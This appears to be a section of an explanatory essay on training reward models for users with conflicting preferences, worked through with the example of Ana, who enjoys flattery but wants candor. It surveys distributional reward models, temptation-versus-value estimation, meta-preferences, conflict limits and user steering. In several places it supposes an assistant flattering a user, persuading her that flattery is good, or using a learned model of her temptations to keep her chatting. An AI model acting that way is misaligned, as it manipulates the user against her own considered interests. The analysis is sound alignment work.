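A developer who has asked Ana the right questions might know that she enjoyed the praise, wishes she hadn't, and wants the mixed answer next time. Training still needs a rule for turning this into a score for each answer. Each of the first four methods below assumes more about Ana than the one before it, and the fifth leaves the decision to her.

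| Method | What the developer assumes | Furthest test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a range of scores for each answer | Both sides show up in her ratings | A small research model |
| Estimate temptation separately from value | Ratings reflect value more than choices do | Simulated users |
| Let higher-order preferences define bias | Her wishes about her desires should prevail | None |
| Limit conflict between layers of preference | Her mind has layers, and they should agree | None |
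| Let her steer | She knows what she wants or can work it out | Leading models with simulated shoppers |

None of these tests used ratings from people whom researchers knew to be divided, and none changed the training of a deployed chatbot.

### Keeping the whole range of scores

Hidden context, such as Ana's state, makes one answer worth different amounts on different occasions. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

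P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose the means of two answers differ by 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula gives a 92% chance that a rater picks the better answer. If both are 2, the chance is 64%. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each score on a fixed list, so the distribution can have several peaks.

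The developer can rank answers by a low point in each answer's range of scores instead of the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, which for a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. An answer that some raters love and others hate ranks low under this method.

Their test, from 2023, is early work. They used the ratings that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harm, and checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one:

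| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range made things worse until the researchers also scored cautiously. They compared existing answers and didn't train a chatbot on the scores.

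The method also estimates how much hidden context there is, using r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers. The rest of the variation comes from hidden context. With the bell curve, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for the harmlessness ratings and 0.53 for the mixture. A developer could tell from a low r² for Ana's ratings that something was missing from the data, but not whether she was divided or careless.

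A bell curve fits Ana's values for praise poorly because they have two peaks. She picks praise over the mixed answer 60% of the time, but a bell curve with the true mean and spread of those values predicts only 27%. Training therefore settles on other means and spreads, and at least two quite different sets fit her choices among the three answers almost perfectly. In one set, only praise has a wide spread, so cautious scoring ranks it last, while in the other, only candor does, and cautious scoring can rank praise first.

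Adding the clumsier version of the mixed answer would show which answers have wide ranges. Ana always prefers the original to the clumsy version, so both must have narrow ranges. She prefers praise to each of them 60% of the time and candor to each of them 40% of the time, so praise and candor must have wide ranges. Cautious scoring then picks the original mixed answer, which also has the highest average value for her.

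Part of the problem is that the formula treats the scores of two answers as independent, although the same mood affects both. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) avoids this by learning a set of complete reward functions, so one function could rank the answers as Ana does when she seeks praise and another as she does when she is reflective. But adding a constant to all of a function's scores changes none of its predictions, so its zero is arbitrary. To make the functions comparable, the researchers subtract each function's median score before looking for low scores. If the functions matched the values in Ana's earlier example, each answer's lowest score would then be −1.8 for praise, −0.6 for candor and 0 for the mixed answer. Subtracting the median still relies on an assumption about how her states compare, which no rating can confirm.

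### A range of any shape

In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) object that a bell curve has only one peak, while people's judgments often form separate clusters. (The objection doesn't apply to the version with a list of scores.) Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score for the answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can form any pattern.

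They compared these patterns with data in which several people had rated the same answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For 43% of the answers, the ratings were at least 2 points apart. The model's scores were closer to the human ratings (an average distance of 0.80) than a baseline that predicted the same spread for every answer (1.03). The scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had both low and high human ratings, but also for 38% of the answers whose ratings were within a point of each other, so a developer who treated clusters as a sign of conflict would get many false alarms.

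Cautious scoring, here the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, improved the choice of the best answer by less than 0.4 percentage points. Setting aside doubtful cases helped far more, raising accuracy on helpfulness from 81% to 88% when Wang and colleagues dropped the 30% of comparisons in which the two ranges were hardest to tell apart. A developer could show Ana the five-question form in doubtful cases like these.

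They also trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, on the new scores. It did slightly better on two standard tests than models trained with ordinary reward models, scoring 74.8 against 73.6 and 71.5 on one of them. But the method's default score is the average of its samples, so this is little evidence about whether training on the spread helps. The repeated ratings also came from different people, so the results concern disagreement between raters rather than conflict within one rater.

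No version of this approach would help if Ana always gave in to praise, because her ratings would be perfectly consistent and the predicted ranges narrow. Caution can also give a rare mood too much weight. If Daniel gives one rating in twenty while he is ashamed, and hates the encouraging answer at those times, that answer's 1st percentile is low however much he likes it otherwise.

### Separating temptation from value

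A second kind of data can reveal a conflict even when the same side always wins. Anwar and colleagues assume that people weigh lasting value more heavily against temptation when they rate than when they choose. Let f be the weight of lasting value in ratings and c its weight in choices. If an item's rating score is F and its choice score is C, some algebra gives

Lasting value = ((1 − c)F − (1 − f)C) / (f − c)

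In the earlier example, f was 0.6 and c was 0.3. The praising answer scored 7.8 as a choice and 6.6 as a rating, while the candid answer scored 3.1 as a choice and 5.2 as a rating. Praise scored higher both times, but the formula correctly gives it a lasting value of 5, compared with 8 for candor. The formula can recover these values because the gap between the two answers narrowed when Ana stopped to rate them.

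The result depends heavily on the weights. If the developer thought f was 0.9, the same scores would give 6.4 for praise and about 5.6 for candor. With c at 0.3, any guess for f above about 0.79 puts praise ahead. Anwar and colleagues' algorithm estimates the weights and the values together by looking for the numbers that best predict many users' ratings and choices. But to test it on real film ratings, they assumed temptation didn't affect ratings, and they had to simulate which films people had been offered.

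They also consider what people do if they don't like what they are offered. A system should choose the item that maximizes

P(she takes it) × its lasting value + P(she doesn't) × the value of what she does instead

Suppose the candid answer has a lasting value of 8 to Ana, but she reads it only half the time. Otherwise she takes her draft to a flattering rival, which is worth 3 to her. Offering candor is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5. If a mixed answer has a lasting value of 7 and she reads it 90% of the time, offering it is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.6, so a little temptation can be useful. Conversely, if a student is avoiding exam revision, the best recommendation may be something dull enough to send him back to it.

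In the simulations, this strategy gave users more lasting value than recommending items by ratings or by clicks. But the simulated users behaved according to the theory, and neither the simulations nor the film data involved a language model. A chatbot developer could try the strategy by comparing Ana's ratings with what she asks for again.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) warns that a system that learns people's values will inevitably learn about their irrationalities too. An estimate of what tempts Ana would help a developer protect her, but it would be just as useful to the company if it later decided to keep her chatting.

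### Letting people define their own biases

Anwar and colleagues leave open what lasting value is. Stuart Armstrong, who later helped prove that one can't separate values from biases using behavior alone, offered an answer in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. An AI system would start with what a person's behavior suggests she wants and then correct it for bias. Something would count as a bias only if she regarded it as one, at some level of her preferences.

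He describes two kinds of correction. One removes an influence the person doesn't want, such as prejudice or worry. The other gives her decisions a quality she would like them to have, such as consistency over time. Ana's pleasure in compliments is an unwanted influence, so the system would discount it. Ben doesn't object to his, so the system would still count it.

Higher-level preferences overrule lower ones, and Armstrong uses an example about cake to show why more than two levels are useful. Many people would like their choice between two options not to depend on a third. But a polite guest with this preference still takes the second-largest slice, which depends on what other slices are on the plate. This breaks her own rule, though on reflection she approves of the exception. Armstrong would allow up to four levels, counting ordinary preferences as the first.

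He doubts that the higher level should always win. Someone may want to procrastinate less, but not if it meant losing much of her imagination. He would like to weight the levels but says it isn't clear how, so for now he lets the higher ones take precedence.

The simplest weighting would subtract a fraction w of whatever the person disowns. Suppose Ana's behavior suggests that praise is worth 10 to her, of which 6 is pleasure she disowns, and that candor is worth 7. Praise is then worth 10 − 6w, so candor ranks higher if w is above 0.5. Suppose a nap is worth 8 to Ruth, all of it pleasure she disowns, and chores are worth 3. The nap ranks higher if w is below 0.625. A weight of 0.6 suits both women, but only by luck. If the nap were worth 5, it would rank higher only if w were below 0.4, and no single weight would suit both.

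*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes a later agenda in which Armstrong would combine preferences from the highest level down, updating the procedure after each one. People's views about how much their ideals should count could then affect the result. That might suit Ana, but Ruth's conscience would presumably lead her to say that it should have authority.

Armstrong suggests keeping an AI system from swaying what people endorse by working only from behavior that the system couldn't have affected, such as the person's behavior over the past year. That would stop an assistant from flattering Ana into endorsing flattery, unless it had already been doing so during that year. The proposal is still a sketch, with no algorithm or experiment.

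### Limiting the conflict a system may cause

Perhaps a developer can avoid ranking Ana's desires and simply stop the assistant from making her conflict worse. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and place desires about one's own motives in the identity layer. If D_t is how much the layers disagree at time t, the system must satisfy

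D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

The tolerance ε is the total conflict allowed, and γ, which is at most 1, can make later conflict count for less.

One suggested measure for D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 when two layers' recommendations match to 1 when they never overlap. If Ana's short-term wants favor praise over candor 90% of the time and her identity favors it 10% of the time, D is 0.53. At 60% and 40%, D is 0.03. If the assistant flatters her daily and keeps D at 0.53, with γ at 1 and ε at 3, it exceeds the limit on the sixth day.

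Limiting total conflict over time has an advantage over scoring single answers, because one compliment does little harm but a year of them might do a lot. The paper presents ε as a limit on the conflict a system induces, but the sum also includes any conflict the person already had. An assistant that met Ana when she was most divided could exceed the limit before it had done anything.

An assistant could also lower the sum by persuading Ana that flattery is good for writers, which would end her conflict by making her more like Ben. Two further limits are meant to prevent this. The system may not shift people's preferences too far or too fast, compared with what would have happened under some baseline system. It also may not increase their factual errors, so it couldn't persuade her by saying that the draft is finished.

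The weakness of limiting influence is that helping Daniel lose his shame could use up as much of the allowed influence as helping him suppress his attraction. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing a system's effects with those of no intervention isn't enough when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction, but they don't say what to compare them with instead.

They also leave the measures and tolerances open and report no experiments, so nobody can train a model this way yet. A developer could still borrow the idea for testing by giving a new model to a random half of willing users and having all of them fill in the five-question form for a month. If users of the new model came to feel more torn than the others, the new model would probably be the cause, because both groups would have started with about the same amount of conflict.

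### Letting users steer

Finally, the developer could leave Ana to resolve her own conflict and make sure the assistant responds when she does. How hard this is depends on what the system is optimized for. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies a system optimized for long interactions. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has a forward-looking side and an impulsive side.

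The system can offer something tempting, worth a to her, or something less tempting, worth the larger amount b. If she always accepts the tempting option, she gets a every time. If she refuses it once and the system learns its lesson, she gets nothing now and b every time after that. When each further interaction counts for γ times as much as the one before, refusing pays if γb is greater than a. Shirali expresses this as the number of interactions she has to look ahead, 1/(1 − γ), which must exceed

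b / (b − a)

If candor is worth 8 to Ana and praise is worth 4, she needs to look only two interactions ahead. If praise is worth 7, she needs to look eight ahead, and if it is worth 7.9, eighty ahead. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the better one, although she also loses less by giving in. The people who have to steer are those whose interests are unusual among the system's users, because when enough users are like Ana, the system offers the better option anyway.

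A button that costs a little effort to press can make steering easier. Pressing it tells the system what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse everything tempting to make the point. If the effort costs k and L is the length of a candid conversation divided by the length of a flattering one, the requirement falls to

(b − La + k) / (b − a)

If b is 8, a is 7, k is 0.5 and flattering conversations are twice as long as candid ones, she needs to look only five interactions ahead instead of eight.

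This is also pure theory. It assumes that users know what each option is worth to them, that the system knows their strategies, and that the user's forward-looking side presses the button. Ana clicks the thumbs-up while she is enjoying the praise, so a button she has to press after every compliment might not help her much.

A setting that Ana chooses once, such as "no compliments until the deadline", should suit her better. The developer could also offer to delay any change to the setting by a day. Present bias made Ana take the praise only when it was immediate, so she has no reason to switch the setting off today if the praise won't come until tomorrow. The delay should be optional and short, because Ruth might use a long one to lock herself into a month of chores.

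Users can already give chatbots standing instructions, and training could make better use of them. If the reward model received the instruction with the prompt and answer, it would see some of the hidden context. It could learn that candor suits people who ask for bluntness, without scoring praise lower when the user is Ben. If Ana then gave a stray compliment a thumbs-up, the developer could record that she enjoyed it and still count the answer as a failure to follow her instruction.

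People who don't yet know what they want can't choose a setting. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that an assistant should help them form preferences as well as ask about existing ones. Its simulated shoppers have no opinion about a feature of a film, book or piece of clothing until the assistant prompts one. They form each opinion after a single prompt and never revise it, whereas real people may need several examples or change their minds. Even with this simplification, leading language models failed to help the shoppers develop their preferences.

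An assistant with this skill would be useful to Carla, who has never thought about whether she likes being flattered. It could show her a kind paragraph and a blunt one about the same page and ask which would help her more with the next draft. Ana has already formed both of her preferences, so the assistant needs only to ask, before reading her work, whether she wants encouragement today or a list of what to fix.
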